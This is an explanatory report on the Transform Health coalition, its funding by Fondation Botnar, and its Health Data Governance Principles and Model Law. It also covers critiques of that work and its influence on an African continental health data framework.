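# Fondation Botnar, Transform Health and the Health Data Governance Principles

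## Who funds Transform Health and how the coalition works

Transform Health is an international coalition of more than 200 organisations that campaigns for fair and well-governed digital health systems. Fondation Botnar, a charitable foundation in Basel, Switzerland, has funded it since 2020. In April 2022 the coalition launched the Health Data Governance Principles (the Principles), a voluntary text on how to handle health data, and it has since pressed governments to agree on a common international standard.

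Health data is information about the health of a person or a population, such as a clinic's record of a pregnancy, a laboratory result, a district's count of malaria cases or the readings from a phone app. Health systems collect more of it every year, but many countries have weak laws on its use, and the laws differ between countries. Health data governance means the rules, institutions and practices that determine who may collect, hold, share and use this data, for what purposes and with what safeguards. Putting such rules into effect can take years. Kenya passed a Digital Health Act in 2023 but only published the regulations needed to implement it in the official gazette in 2025, according to Transform Health's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). The regulations cover the management of health information, health apps and the exchange of data between systems.

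Kirsten Mathieson, the coalition's policy and advocacy lead, argued in a 2023 interview with the Datasphere Initiative, a data governance group, that a general privacy law is not enough for health data. She said health data needs extra protection because its misuse can lead to discrimination, but that it also benefits other people's health. A law that only restricted access would hamper disease control and research, so the coalition asks for rules on sharing as well as privacy.

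The wider aim is universal health coverage, which means that everyone can get the health services they need without financial hardship. Governments have set a goal of achieving this by 2030. About half of the world's population still lacks essential services. Digital tools could extend care and lower its cost, but many projects duplicate one another and never grow beyond a pilot. The coalition blames this mainly on uncoordinated investment and weak regulation, according to *Transform Health*, a project page on Fondation Botnar's website.

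Those are matters for governments, so the coalition lobbies them. Its main international target is the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting at which member states decide the policies of the World Health Organization (WHO). A smaller WHO body, the Executive Board, prepares the Assembly's business. The coalition wants the Assembly to endorse a global framework that sets a shared standard for national health data laws and for sharing data across borders.

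### Fondation Botnar and its grants

Fondation Botnar dates from 2003 and continues the philanthropy of Marcela and Octav Botnar. It works for the wellbeing of young people, especially in cities and online, and funds research, advocacy and start-up companies. According to its *Annual report 2025* (2026), it held assets of 4.07 billion Swiss francs (CHF) at the end of 2025. It has committed CHF 900 million to a single institute for immune research in Basel, much more than any sum discussed below.

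Sources differ by up to two years on when the coalition began. Fondation Botnar wrote in its *Annual Report 2019* (2025) that it had convened a coalition called "Digital Transformation for Universal Health Coverage 2030" in 2019. *Transform Health*, an entry in the third-party database LittleSis, gives 2018, while the coalition celebrated its fifth anniversary in 2025, which implies a 2020 start. The group probably first met under the longer name and took its present one in 2020. The annual report's list of partners includes the global health non-profit PATH, the advocacy group Women Deliver and the Partnership for Maternal, Newborn and Child Health. An early Fondation Botnar project page, also titled *Transform Health*, adds the Joep Lange Institute, PharmAccess Foundation and Medicus Mundi Switzerland. LittleSis counts Botnar itself as the seventh founder.

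Fondation Botnar lists the grants its board approves each year. The lists in its *Annual Report 2020* (2025), *Our Year 2021* (2024) and *Our Year 2023 Annual Report* (2024) include five grants for Transform Health or its youth council.

| Approved | Recipient | Purpose | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | PATH | "Ongoing support" for the coalition | USD 375,778 | 2021 |
| 2020 | Transform Health | Main grant | USD 4,998,500 | 2021–2023 |
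| 2021 | Transform Health Association | Youth council | CHF 371,900 | 2021–2023 |
| 2023 | Transform Health Association | Youth council | CHF 378,900 | 2023–2025 |
| 2023 | Transform Health Association | Main grant | CHF 7,578,012 | 2024–2026 |

These come to about USD 5.4 million plus CHF 8.3 million, excluding anything the board approved in 2022. The main grant rose from an average of USD 1.7 million a year to CHF 2.5 million a year, and the second main grant made up about 11 per cent of the CHF 69.6 million that the board approved for new projects and programmes in 2023. All of these are commitments, which the foundation books in full in the year of approval. It does not publish how much it then pays each recipient.

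The annual reports of Botnar and the coalition don't show what share of the coalition's budget Botnar's funding covers. In its 2025 report, the coalition thanks its "donors and partners" for flexible support, but it doesn't name any donors or include accounts, so its total income and the contributions of its other funders are missing.

### Members, committees and goals

The grant lists also show that PATH received some of the early money on the coalition's behalf, and that by 2021 the recipient was the coalition's own legal body, the Transform Health Association. An Executive Committee oversees the coalition and acts as its board of directors, according to Transform Health's *Our Vision*. Christoph Benn has been president since 2021. Mathilde Forslund, the founding executive director and now chief executive, reports to the committee and is one of the six signatories of the committee's message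 in the 2025 report. More than 60 per cent of the secretariat's staff work from low- and middle-income countries.

Partner organisations do much of the detailed work in standing groups called circles and in short-term working groups that any partner may join. Benn co-chairs the circle on resources and investment, which brings together international organisations, government donors, civil society and foundations. A six-member Youth Council represents a network of 65 youth-led organisations.

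At the end of 2025 the coalition had 230 partners, 96 of them global and 134 national. A year earlier, according to Transform Health's *Coalition growth and development*, it had 81 global and 134 national partners, so all the net growth was global. The national partners belong to coalitions in Ecuador, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico and Senegal, which differ considerably. Mexico's has 27 member organisations, including government bodies and companies, so "civil society coalition" is a loose description. A local organisation coordinates each coalition. Two coordinators changed in 2025, when the Center for Indonesia's Strategic Development Initiatives replaced the Indonesian public health association, and PATH India took over from the WISH Foundation, with a focus on the state of Rajasthan.

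The coalition's 2025 report gives inconsistent figures for the share of partners that represent or work directly with young people, women and other marginalised groups. The share is about 30 per cent in one part of the report and nearly half in another. The definitions may differ, but the coalition does not explain the discrepancy.

The coalition has three goals: political will for digital health, stronger health data governance, and increased and better coordinated investment. Its main text on investment is *Closing the Digital Divide*, a 2022 report on funding in low- and lower-middle-income countries. The report identified gaps in domestic and foreign funding and, according to the Asia eHealth Information Network's *Transform Health*, a lack of public information on current spending. The coalition has since called for better tracking of investment and for costed national digital health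 strategies, which is slightly inconsistent with publishing an annual report that has no accounts.

### Why a funder might choose a coalition

Botnar could have funded a single charity or WHO instead of a coalition, as it has in related fields. It awarded Amnesty International GBP 8.5 million for 2022–2028 to work on the digital rights of children and young people, and in 2019 it granted WHO's new digital health and data units about USD 4.2 million.

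A funder that supports a single charity deals with one board and one budget, and can see fairly easily what its money bought. Amnesty could choose the video platform TikTok as a target and start a petition without first getting 200 partners to agree. But a single charity has limited reach, because it has its own brand and priorities, and a health ministry can dismiss its demand as the view of one pressure group.

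WHO has more authority than any charity and a standing relationship with health ministries, but its staff act on mandates from member states. A grant to WHO can therefore pay for better guidance, but not easily for a campaign to get those states to ask for a new standard. When a private donor funds a body that sets norms, people may also suspect that the donor bought the norm.

A coalition can do that campaigning. Only governments can pass an Assembly resolution, and persuading them takes people whom officials in each capital already know. In Ecuador, for example, governments and mandates changed often, so the national coalition worked with technical leads rather than political appointees. It also developed courses with the Ministry of Public Health that reached over 7,600 health professionals. But a coalition spends time and money getting its members to agree, and when a law changes, many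 others can claim the credit.

Botnar likewise concluded in its 2025 report that policy adoption and budget commitments were more likely when it worked with the public sector and broad coalitions. This is a funder's judgement of its own portfolio, so it deserves only moderate weight. Still, a coalition looks like the right way to run a campaign that is meant to end in a vote by governments, and the grants to WHO complement it.

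### Independence from the foundation

Nobody from Botnar appears to sit on the Executive Committee, since none of the six people who signed the committee's 2025 message is listed among the board members or staff in the foundation's report for that year. The links are indirect. According to Transform Health's page *Christoph Benn*, the president is a director at the Joep Lange Institute. Botnar gave that institute CHF 300,000 in 2020, partly to support a "Resource & Investment Circle", evidently the one that Benn co-chairs. It gave the institute another CHF 370,000 in 2021 for work on the investment case for digital health. Five of the six other founding partners have also received Botnar grants. The sixth, PharmAccess, does not appear in the grant lists for 2019–2021 and 2023–2025.

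Botnar and its partners also set up the youth council, which Botnar then funded through two grants to the association. In 2025 the coalition made the council a permanent part of its structure, with youth representatives on the Executive Committee.

None of this amounts to control. PATH, for example, has many other donors and could disagree with Botnar. Botnar's influence over what the coalition asks for is harder to assess. In its 2019 report, before the Principles existed, Botnar already advocated "national and global governance mechanisms" for health data and wanted WHO, the UN and national governments to lead. The coalition later asked for much the same thing. Botnar may have shaped the coalition's position, or it may have brought together people who already agreed with it. A public disagreement between Botnar and the coalition would help settle the question, but their annual reports record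 none.

Botnar has also taken part in the campaign. In Fondation Botnar's *Our Year 2022*, its then chief executive Stefan Germann described the foundation as advocating "together with Transform Health", and Transform Health's *Moving along in the digital transformation of health* lists the foundation among the partners in an event at the 2022 Assembly. The foundation gave a further CHF 2.0 million to Governing Health Futures 2030, a commission of *The Lancet* and the *Financial Times* on digital health and young people. The commission helped to run consultations on the Principles, and its successor, the Digital Transformations for Health Lab at the University of Geneva, received CHF 4.6 million.

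This overlap seems a more serious problem than any seat on a committee. A health ministry official could hear a similar case from a coalition, an expert commission and a WHO unit, and assume they are independent when one foundation has helped fund all three. Their arguments may be sound, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, and the official can only allow for that if each of them discloses the funding.

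Botnar also has a smaller financial interest in health data rules, because it invests in health technology companies that those rules affect. One of them is Huna, a Brazilian firm that uses artificial intelligence to look for early signs of cancer in blood tests and received USD 150,000 in 2025. The sums are tiny compared with the foundation's assets, and nothing suggests that they shaped the campaign.

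### Evaluation and the aid cuts of 2025

Neither organisation's annual reports contain an evaluation of the grants themselves. Botnar commissioned an outside evaluation of the whole foundation in 2022 and used it to refine its strategy. Transform Health commissioned a mid-term evaluation of its national work and published a summary in its 2025 report, without naming the evaluator. The evaluation found that the programme was on track and that people interviewed or consulted in all six countries rated the coalition as credible and effective. It also found that the coalition needed to update its national plans for how change comes about, avoid the impression of "scope drift", and document how marginalised people influence the content of policy, not only that they attend meetings.

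The coalition's larger claims of impact are less informative. It says its 2025 work affected more than 500 million people, a figure based on the populations of countries and states. Indonesia accounts for 283 million of them, roughly its entire population, because 26 public health institutions adopted a digital health curriculum.

Governments cut foreign aid heavily in 2025. The Executive Committee reported that many partners and government counterparts faced restructuring and funding withdrawals, which directly affected programmes, but it gave no figure for the coalition's own losses. Botnar's money comes from its investments, so aid cuts do not directly reduce it. If other donors have pulled back, the coalition now depends more on Botnar.

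That matters because the current main grant ends in 2026. Neither Fondation Botnar's *Our Year Annual Report 2024* (2025) nor the report for 2025 lists a successor, though a renewal approved during 2026 would not yet appear. New grants across the whole foundation fell from CHF 55 million in 2024 to CHF 8.6 million in 2025. The foundation said that in 2025 it was consolidating its experience in digital health and shifting its focus towards broader youth rights and wellbeing. The coalition has promised to track progress over the next five years on its *Roadmap to 2030*, a plan for digital health that it launched in December 2025.

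## How the Principles were written and what they require

Transform Health spent almost two years on the Principles, from a review of existing rules in 2020 to the launch on World Health Day, 7 April 2022. *Strengthening health data governance* (Holly, Thom and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of the process. All six authors belong to the coalition's Policy Circle, the group of about a dozen experts that guided the drafting, and one is the coalition's policy lead. They declare these ties in the article, which is best read as an account by participants.

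### From a review to a launch

In 2020 the coalition commissioned PATH, one of its founding partners, to review how the world governs health data. PATH's team read 113 policies, articles and reports and interviewed ten experts. It found four broad approaches. The European Union protects individuals strictly, the United States leaves more to companies, China gives control to the state, and Japan promotes a middle course meant to encourage innovation. The team also concluded that existing international texts did not centre on equity and human rights, and that their drafters had left out the countries and communities with the most to gain or lose. It recommended that the coalition write a set of principles. Holly and colleagues cite the review as unpublished, so outsiders can't easily check how PATH reached these findings.

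Participants at a meeting in December 2020, including WHO, agreed that such a text would be useful. In March 2021 four regional organisations held workshops for Asia, Latin America, Africa, and the Middle East and North Africa, with 17 to 30 people at each. One participant asked, "How do we find the balance between individual data rights and public rights?" In April, 29 people discussed the results at a global workshop, and the coalition then wrote a first draft. In July it took the draft to two meetings with Wilton Park, a British conference organiser, one for experts and one for young people.

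On 27 September 2021 more than 40 people met online to discuss the latest draft and how to get governments to endorse it. They also debated whether governments or civil society should lead the work on a global framework, according to Transform Health's account of the workshop. A public consultation then ran for about a month through an online form, and the coalition finished the text at the end of the year. The coalition counts more than 200 contributors from over 130 organisations.

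Holly and colleagues name two funders, Fondation Botnar and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. The published Principles credit only Botnar. The foundation also took part in the drafting through Ulla Jasper, one of the twelve Policy Circle members the text lists. Another member was Beatrice Murage of Philips, which makes medical equipment. Jasper's membership gave Botnar a more direct link to the coalition's positions than its ties to the Executive Committee did.

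### The eight principles

Transform Health's *Health Data Governance Principles* groups eight principles under three objectives and adds 50 "core elements" on how to put them into practice. The coalition wrote the text for governments, companies, donors, researchers and charities. It deliberately did not rank the principles, so none automatically takes precedence when two conflict.

The first objective is to protect people, and it has three principles:

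- **Protect individuals and communities.** A government or company should define why it needs data before collecting any. It should collect personal data only when necessary and with informed consent, remove identifying details where needed, and specify which uses are unacceptable, such as surveillance that has nothing to do with health.
- **Build trust in data systems.** People should be able to refuse further uses of their data, withdraw consent and complain about misuse, with independent oversight. The text allows exceptions to consent for life-saving care where someone else must decide, for cases such as emergencies where asking everyone would seriously obstruct public health, for justified legal requirements, and for aggregate data such as district totals.
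- **Ensure data security.** Organisations should encrypt data, audit their systems and tell people about breaches. They should also consider federated systems, in which data stays at or near the hospital that collected it and approved users analyse it without moving it to a central store.

The Principles protect communities as well as individuals because data can harm people who never provided any. If a dataset without names shows that one neighbourhood has a high rate of HIV, landlords or police can act against everyone who lives there. A law that protects only identifiable persons may give those residents no claim. The Principles therefore call for collective consent "where appropriate", for example from patients with a rare disease, but don't explain who may give it on a group's behalf.

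The second objective is to promote health value, which means getting more benefit for patients and the public out of the data:

- **Enhance health systems and services.** Governments should use data to improve care and planning. They should train frontline health workers to use it and give communities more say over it, not less.
- **Promote data sharing and interoperability.** Interoperability means that different computer systems can exchange data because they use common formats. Governments should set rules for sharing between agencies, companies and countries, with different levels of access for different users. A new use of old data needs new consent.
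- **Facilitate innovation using health data.** Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies must follow the same rules as everyone else. Governments should build public data infrastructure that innovators can use, and may offer "sandboxes" for testing products under controlled conditions.

The third objective is to prioritise equity:

- **Promote equitable benefits from health data.** Data should represent all groups fairly. Organisations should look for bias, explain their practices in accessible language and share the gains with the people who contributed data.
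- **Establish data rights and ownership.** Governments should write these rights into law and define who owns, holds and processes data. Those who contribute data should have rights over products made from it, including AI.

Ownership is the most difficult of these ideas. A person who owns a bicycle can keep others from riding it, but a hospital needs to keep and use its own copy of a patient's record. The drafters use "ownership" to mean the rights to know how others use the data, to control that use and to benefit from it. They also separate ownership from access, so a hospital can hold and read a record without owning it. Their suggested legal definition gives ownership to "the individual or community providing the data". The "or" leaves open who prevails if a patient wants to share a record and the community objects.

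Benefit sharing means that people who contribute data receive part of what others gain from it. The Principles do not prescribe a form for this benefit, which could be better local services, free use of a product or a share of the revenue. To make ownership and benefit sharing workable, the Principles recommend data trusts and data cooperatives, which set rules for a pool of data and help its contributors exercise their rights. Neutral third parties or the contributors' representatives could run these institutions.

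### An invented example: two million hospital records

Suppose a health ministry holds two million records from public hospitals. A foreign company asks to use them to train a system that detects early kidney disease from blood tests. The company would sell the system at home and abroad. The patients agreed to the use of their data for their own treatment, but nobody asked them about research or commercial products.

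The principle on protecting individuals and communities rules out the simplest deal, giving the company a copy of everything. The ministry must assess the risks, limit the company to the details it needs, remove names and forbid uses such as selling risk scores to insurers. It must also consider harm to groups. If kidney disease is common among sugar cane workers in one province, employers elsewhere could use that finding to turn away anyone from the area.

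Consent is harder because the principles on trust and on data sharing, read strictly, would require the ministry to seek it from two million people, some of whom have moved or died. None of the exceptions clearly fits, since there is no emergency and the company needs individual records rather than totals. Parliament could pass a law to authorise the project, but the ministry would still have to show that bypassing consent was necessary and proportionate. The text also has no clear rule on whether consent is still needed once names are removed.

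The security principle is more useful in practice. The ministry could keep the records on servers it controls, let the company train its system there and audit what the company takes out.

Under the principle on health systems, the ministry would ask what its own patients gain. If rural clinics can't run the blood tests, the system will do little for many of the people whose records trained it. The principles on sharing and innovation support the project, provided that the company accepts the same rules as everyone else, and a sandbox would let the ministry test the system before hospitals rely on it. Under the principle on equitable benefits, the ministry would also check whom the data leaves out. People too poor to reach a hospital will be missing from the records, so the system may work less well for them. The ownership principle gives patients and communities a say over the project and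 a share in the product, perhaps through a trust that negotiates for them.

The principles conflict if the sugar cane province refuses to share its records. Sharing and innovation favor including them, as does fair representation, because a system trained without the province's workers may miss the disease in them. Community control favors leaving the records out. The drafters ask for a balance between people's rights and the value of data to society, but they don't say how to find one.

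The Principles also leave out some matters that would decide whether the contract was fair. They don't set the size of the patients' share or cover what happens when a patient withdraws after the system has been trained. Deleting the patient's record from the hospital's database does not remove what the system has already learned from it.

The Principles would therefore help the ministry reject a bad contract and negotiate a better one. But two ministries could apply them in good faith and reach opposite decisions on the same request.

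### What they add to the OECD recommendation

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries, had dealt with much of this six years earlier in its *Recommendation of the Council on Health Data Governance* (2016). The Recommendation lists twelve elements of a national framework, including public consultation, consent, security and training. It covers personal health data used for health-related purposes in the public interest.

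The OECD text gives the ministry a clearer route to a decision on the hospital records. Under it, governments should specify lawful alternatives to consent where asking is impracticable, and let people object where possible. Independent reviewers from several disciplines should help assess whether the use is in the public interest, and the government should then publish a summary of its approval decisions. But the twelve elements don't include collective consent, community ownership or a right to a share in the resulting product. These three provisions are the Principles' main additions, along with their attention to marginalised groups.

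Neither the Principles nor the OECD recommendation is legally binding, but the recommendation carries a political commitment, and OECD committees check on progress. Their 2022 report found that many participating countries were still working towards implementation, and the next report is due in 2027. Countries outside the OECD may also adhere to the recommendation, so Holly and colleagues somewhat overstate the case when they describe the Principles as the first "comprehensive, globally-applicable" set. The Principles have a stronger claim to be new in their treatment of community rights and in who took part in the drafting.

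### The decolonial critique

Belinda Rawson, a legal scholar at the University of Warwick, disputes both of those strengths. *Health data justice, epistemological delinking and vernacularisation* (Rawson, 2025) applies a decolonial critique, which looks for ways colonial power survives in present institutions, including in whose knowledge counts.

Rawson starts with how companies and states take data from marginalised communities without consent or any return, which she compares to colonial extraction. Rules against this can repeat the problem if they treat Western ideas of rights as universal. For example, people in some African societies understand privacy more through communal values than through individual liberty. Rawson argues that the Principles borrow heavily from the language of the EU's data protection law and build on existing international norms, and that the coalition assumes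 countries need and want a global consensus. She also notes that the coalition has not published how many participants came from companies, public bodies and civil society, or how many worked at community level, so it is unclear how far the drafting was "bottom-up".

Transform Health forwarded an August 2023 survey to all 130 organisations that had endorsed the Principles by then, and 28 replied. Fourteen found the Principles easy to understand and use. Others called them "too abstract" or "vague and self-contradictory", and about half wanted translations into local languages. One respondent said that universal models of this kind felt like "a bit of an imposition" and that nobody had asked "what rights we actually need".

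Rawson proposes three remedies. The first is health data justice, which means new rules should start from the needs and wishes of marginalised communities. The second is epistemological delinking, or no longer treating Western knowledge as the default. The third is the vernacularisation of human rights, which means adapting rights to local languages, customs and institutions. Her examples are Indigenous frameworks in Canada, New Zealand and Australia. In Canada, First Nations assert ownership, control, access and possession of data about their own people.

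Holly and colleagues wrote before this critique, but their article partly answers it. They report that the regional workshops came first so that the priorities of low- and middle-income countries would shape the text, and that women, young people and representatives of marginalised communities attended each one. They also write that countries must adapt the Principles and that a global framework "cannot be a one-size-fits-all model". On its policy page, Transform Health likewise calls for national and community guidance that suits the cultural context. The Principles name neocolonialism as a harm, and they go well beyond European data protection law by providing for collective consent and community ownership.

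That answers much of the objection to the content. Rawson also overstates the effect of adoption by the World Health Assembly when she writes that it would make the Principles legally binding, because Assembly resolutions normally are not binding. The survey is weak evidence, since fewer than a quarter of the endorsers replied and several of the harshest remarks, including the one about imposition, came from the same respondent. But everyone in the sample had endorsed the Principles, so their complaints are hard to dismiss as hostility.

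The objection to the process is stronger, because few communities could have spoken directly at workshops of 17 to 30 people, which regional networks ran mostly for organisations. The assurance that marginalised people attended comes from the organisers. A breakdown of the 200 contributors by type and level of organisation would largely settle the matter.

### What endorsement commits anyone to

An organisation endorses the Principles by filling in a form, Transform Health's *Endorse the Health Data Governance Principles* (2022). It uploads its logo and a statement signed by a senior leader, and commits to using the Principles in its policies, programmes and advocacy. It answers separately whether it supports a global framework, so it can endorse the Principles without joining that campaign. It does not have to say how it intends to use them. The form includes no deadline, reporting duty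 or penalty for doing nothing.

Few endorsers seem to have set aside money to implement the Principles. Of the 17 that answered Rawson's question about this, one had a budget, three planned to create one and 13 had none.

Nearly 50 organisations had endorsed the Principles at launch. In its annual report for 2022, Transform Health (2024) put the total at over 150, against a target of 50 by the end of that year. That figure looks too high for 2022, because the coalition had only 130 endorsers to contact for Rawson's survey in August 2023. The latest count, in Transform Health's *Health data governance in the digital age* (2026), is more than 170 organisations and governments.

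The three governments on the list are Cameroon, Sri Lanka and the Philippines, according to Transform Health's *2023 Annual Report*. The report does not specify which ministry or official signed for each country, or what the governments promised to change.

Some endorsers also helped to write the text or run the coalition. STOPAIDS (2022), a British network that works on HIV, announced its endorsement on launch day and said it had contributed to the consultation. Christoph Benn, the coalition's president, signed the Joep Lange Institute's endorsement. This is not improper, but it means that the number of endorsers partly reflects the size of the coalition's own network.

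Use of the Principles is better evidence of their influence than endorsement. Researchers at the Ludwig Boltzmann Institute for Digital Health and Prevention drew on the Principles for a guide to governing data from mobile health services in poorer countries. The coalition reported in 2022 that Kenya's draft national framework for health data governance "leans heavily" on them, although Kenya's government is not one of the three that endorsed them.

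## Turning the Principles into national and regional law

The Principles state aims, and an organisation can endorse them and then ignore them without breaking any law. Transform Health therefore turned to legislation in 2023. A statute assigns duties to particular people, gives someone the power to check on them and sets penalties.

Ireland's *Health Information Act 2026* illustrates the difference between the Principles and a law, though it did not come out of the coalition's work. The Principles say that governments should set rules for sharing data. Under Section 7 of the Act, anyone treating a patient must forward health data to others treating the same patient if they consider the data relevant, necessary and proportionate. This leaves some room for judgement, but a hospital knows that the duty applies to it and for what purpose.

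Transform Health wanted national laws for similar reasons. Such laws would hold everyone who collects or uses health data in a country to account and give people a way to seek redress. They would also let companies, charities and public bodies know in advance which rules apply.

### From minimum standards to a Model Law

The coalition first proposed "minimum standards", the essential points that every country's rules on health data should cover. In late 2023, it and its partners gathered views through an online survey, national meetings and digital health conferences in Kigali (19 October), Cape Town (2 November), Jakarta (6 November) and Panama City (21 November). They asked what already worked, where the gaps were and which existing standards they could build on.

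By April 2024 the minimum standards had become a draft Model Law, template legislation that countries can adapt. According to Transform Health's *Public consultation on a draft model law (7-30th April)* (2024), the draft combined core elements, guidance and sample legal text. A government could use it to amend existing laws or write a new one.

Anyone can check whether a country meets a minimum standard, but Transform Health says countries may use the Model Law "fully or in part", so a government that copies two clauses has used it as intended. This flexibility makes the Model Law easier for governments to accept, but makes its success harder to judge.

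A team of lawyers wrote the draft, drawing on the Principles, other international texts and reviews of the law in more than 30 countries. An expert advisory group guided them, and the coalition's circles and a working group of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's public health agency, gave feedback. The OECD also helped lead the work, according to Transform Health's *Towards more robust health data governance driven by country leadership and collaboration*. The coalition has since published reports on 24 countries, nine of them in Africa, according to allAfrica's *Africa Leading the Way*.

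The public could comment from 7 to 30 April 2024, in English, French, Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. The coalition also planned an open online forum, interviews with experts, and sessions for young people and members of parliament. It was due to present an updated draft on 28 May, at an event alongside the World Health Assembly. That left only four weeks to work through comments from several hundred people.

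Fondation Botnar says that the process engaged more than 1,000 stakeholders from over 65 countries. About 500 people from 65 countries contributed before the lawyers wrote the draft, and more than 550 people from over 35 countries commented on it. The total appears to combine these two rounds, so anyone who took part in both may have been counted twice. The figures don't show how many governments took part or what the lawyers changed in response to comments.

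### What the draft contained

Davis, Sekalala and colleagues published the most detailed criticism of the draft, *Seven proposals for the Model Law on Health Data Governance*, in May 2024. The six authors include Rawson and the advocacy manager of STOPAIDS, which had endorsed the Principles. They welcomed the coalition's leadership, so the criticism came partly from allies. It applies to the draft and may not apply to the final text.

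The draft assumed that a country already had a strong, fully working data protection law. It therefore added health-specific rules to the general rules for personal data.

The draft's provisions on rights introduced "health data generators", who would have proprietary rights, similar to an owner's, and interests in data. Davis and colleagues rightly asked the coalition to explain the idea better. A blood test result comes from the patient, the clinic that took the sample and the laboratory that analysed it. If a law counts all three as generators, the patient may have to compete with two institutions for control of the result. The Principles are just as unclear about who prevails, but if the ambiguity were in a statute, a court would have to resolve it.

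The draft proposed an independent tribunal to deal with breaches. One purpose of the Model Law is to make national laws compatible, so that countries can share data with safeguards in place. Davis and colleagues found that the draft put little responsibility on multinational companies, and asked for better protection against firms that move people's data abroad without consent. They also questioned its reference to the international pandemic accord, which governments were still negotiating. They thought the accord's text at the time did not protect human rights or deal with data protection.

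Davis and colleagues also found that the draft did not require governments to consult civil society and communities. It mentioned data literacy but had no specific provisions on it, and it had no language on the rights of the people most harmed by privacy breaches, such as people living with HIV, sex workers and Indigenous peoples. If they read the draft correctly, much of the Principles' concern for marginalised groups was lost when lawyers turned the Principles into legal text.

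In the invented case of the two million hospital records, a statute could settle whether the ministry may let a company use the records without asking every patient, a question the Principles leave open. If the law required consent, the ministry could not waive it just because the project looked worthwhile. A company that broke the rules could face a penalty, and patients could complain to a regulator or a court instead of relying on the ministry's goodwill.

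### Problems with a template

A country that already has a data protection law risks having two sets of rules and two enforcers. If a hospital lost patient records, for example, the data protection authority could investigate the hospital while a health data tribunal heard the patients' complaints, and the two might reach different conclusions. According to Davis and colleagues, people on the consultation calls objected to the tribunal because existing courts may already handle such cases.

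There is still a good case for separate rules on health data. Transform Health's *Strengthening health data governance in Africa* points out that the African Union's 2022 Data Policy Framework recommends them because health data needs stricter protection than most other data. The existing data protection authority could apply these rules, with help from people who understand hospitals, so a separate tribunal isn't needed. This arrangement is cheaper and looks better for most countries.

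Other countries lack the general law that the draft took for granted. In 2020 only about half of African countries had data protection legislation, compared with 66 per cent of countries worldwide, according to *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence for Public Health Systems in Africa*, a 2026 review. Some have since passed such laws. The Democratic Republic of the Congo did so in 2023, but PATH's *The road to effective data privacy guidelines* reports that a ministry was serving as the interim data protection authority. A ministry in that position has to enforce the law against other parts of its own government.

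A good law doesn't guarantee good enforcement either. The legal scholars Igbinedion and Igbinedion describe Nigeria's system for health data as "normatively robust but operationally patchy". A template can improve the wording of a law, but it can't supply inspectors, training or a budget. Rawson found that the organisations trying to apply the Principles also reported a lack of money and technical expertise, and problems with training staff. A government that can afford only one working regulator would probably do more for patients by funding its data protection authority properly than by setting up a new body.

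Rawson notes that many countries in the global South modelled their data protection laws on the European Union's, often without adapting them enough to local conditions. Starting from a finished text saves a small ministry with few lawyers months of work, but the text may give powers to an office that doesn't exist, or make a national ministry responsible for hospitals that provincial governments run. Davis and colleagues feared that a model law would make national laws more alike without addressing the inequalities between countries.

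The coalition responds that the Model Law is a blueprint to adapt. It has published an implementation guide and a tool for assessing existing laws. It recommends that a government first review its laws and identify the gaps, then consult widely and agree a national plan. This reasonably answers the objection about local fit, provided that ministries do the review before copying clauses.

The case for letting countries choose among the sample clauses is less convincing given the coalition's other aim of making laws compatible enough for data to cross borders. If one country adopts only the clauses on consent and its neighbour only those on security, a researcher who needs data from both still faces two different systems. The coalition could reduce this conflict by naming a few provisions that must match everywhere and letting countries decide the rest. This would be close to the minimum standards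 the coalition started with.

### The African framework

The coalition's legislative work has advanced furthest in Africa. Transform Health and the Pan African Health Informatics Association jointly host Africa CDC's flagship initiative on health data governance. At a meeting in Cairo in 2025, Africa CDC announced that it would lead work on a common framework for the continent. It planned to ask member states to endorse the framework at the African Union summit in February 2026, according to allAfrica's *Africa Sets Course to Strengthen and Harmonise Health Data Governance*.

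The framework was not ready in time for the summit, where heads of state encouraged countries to speed up adoption of the "forthcoming" text, Africa CDC (2026) reported. On 22 October 2026 the agency announced that member states had validated the framework, in a statement allAfrica published as *AU Member States Validate African Continental Health Data Governance Framework* (2026). The African Union has not yet adopted it. Africa CDC still has to make the agreed amendments and take the text through the Union's policy process. It expects the Union to consider the text in 2027, about a year later than first planned.

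The framework is meant to guide countries in writing their own laws and to set common safeguards for sharing data during outbreaks. It proposes a federated approach, in which countries share information across borders but keep oversight of their national systems. In February the heads of state had also encouraged countries to connect to Africa CDC's Central Data Repository. The two plans are compatible if the repository receives only limited data, such as case counts, but governments will need to agree on what it may hold.

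Transform Health says it supported the drafting with tools and technical advice and brought member states together to discuss the text. Africa CDC confirms that the coalition was a partner in developing and validating the framework, and says it will help countries implement it. This is the best evidence that the coalition's legislative work has had influence, because it comes from an intergovernmental body and not only from the coalition. But the confirmation doesn't show how much of the Model Law is in the framework. Africa CDC's announcement lists the African Union's data protection convention, data policy and digital strategy as foundations, and mentions neither the Principles nor the Model Law.

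The emphasis has also shifted towards states. The Principles give ownership of data to individuals and communities, whereas Jean Kaseya, Africa CDC's director-general, said that the framework "puts governments in the lead" and that health sovereignty begins with "owning, protecting and using our own data". Data sovereignty is the claim that a country or community should control data about its own people and share in the benefits. A government could keep its data out of the hands of foreign companies and still give its own patients little say. Whether the framework prevents that will depend on the rights it gives patients and how countries write those rights into law.

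African Union texts on data can take years to have any effect. Governments adopted the convention on cyber security and data protection in 2014, but it only came into force in June 2023. A framework could take effect sooner because, unlike a treaty, it doesn't need ratification. But it will give patients no enforceable rights until their own parliaments act.

### Evidence from individual countries

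By March 2026 Transform Health counted 13 countries under "national engagement to date". *Health data governance frameworks In the era of AI* (2026) names Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi, Rwanda, Senegal, Tanzania, Uganda and Zambia in Africa, Mongolia, Nepal and Vietnam in Asia, and Ecuador and Mexico in Latin America. It doesn't cite a law, a bill or a date for any of them, and "engagement" could mean anything from one workshop to help with drafting. A bill with clauses that match the Model Law, or a ministry's statement that it had used the text, would be much stronger evidence. But the Model Law is less than three years old, and few countries write and pass a new health law that quickly.

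Kenya is not on the list, although it has a national coalition and an enacted law. Its Digital Health Act was passed in 2023, so it can't be based on the 2024 Model Law. The Act could have drawn on the Principles, but the coalition claims influence on a different Kenyan document, the draft national framework. Kenya may have influenced the African framework more than the Model Law has influenced Kenya. Ayub Manya, a senior official in Kenya's health ministry, cited the country's experience when he welcomed the African framework.

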